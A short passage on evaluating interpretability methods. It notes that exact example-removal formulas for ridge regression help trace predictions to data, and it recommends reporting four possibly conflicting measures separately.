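The four measures may give conflicting results. Exact solutions start with an advantage in tracing predictions to data, because the formula for removing an example is exact for ridge regression. That advantage doesn't show whether a person can predict the model's next answer, so the experimenters should report each measure separately rather than average them into a single interpretability score.
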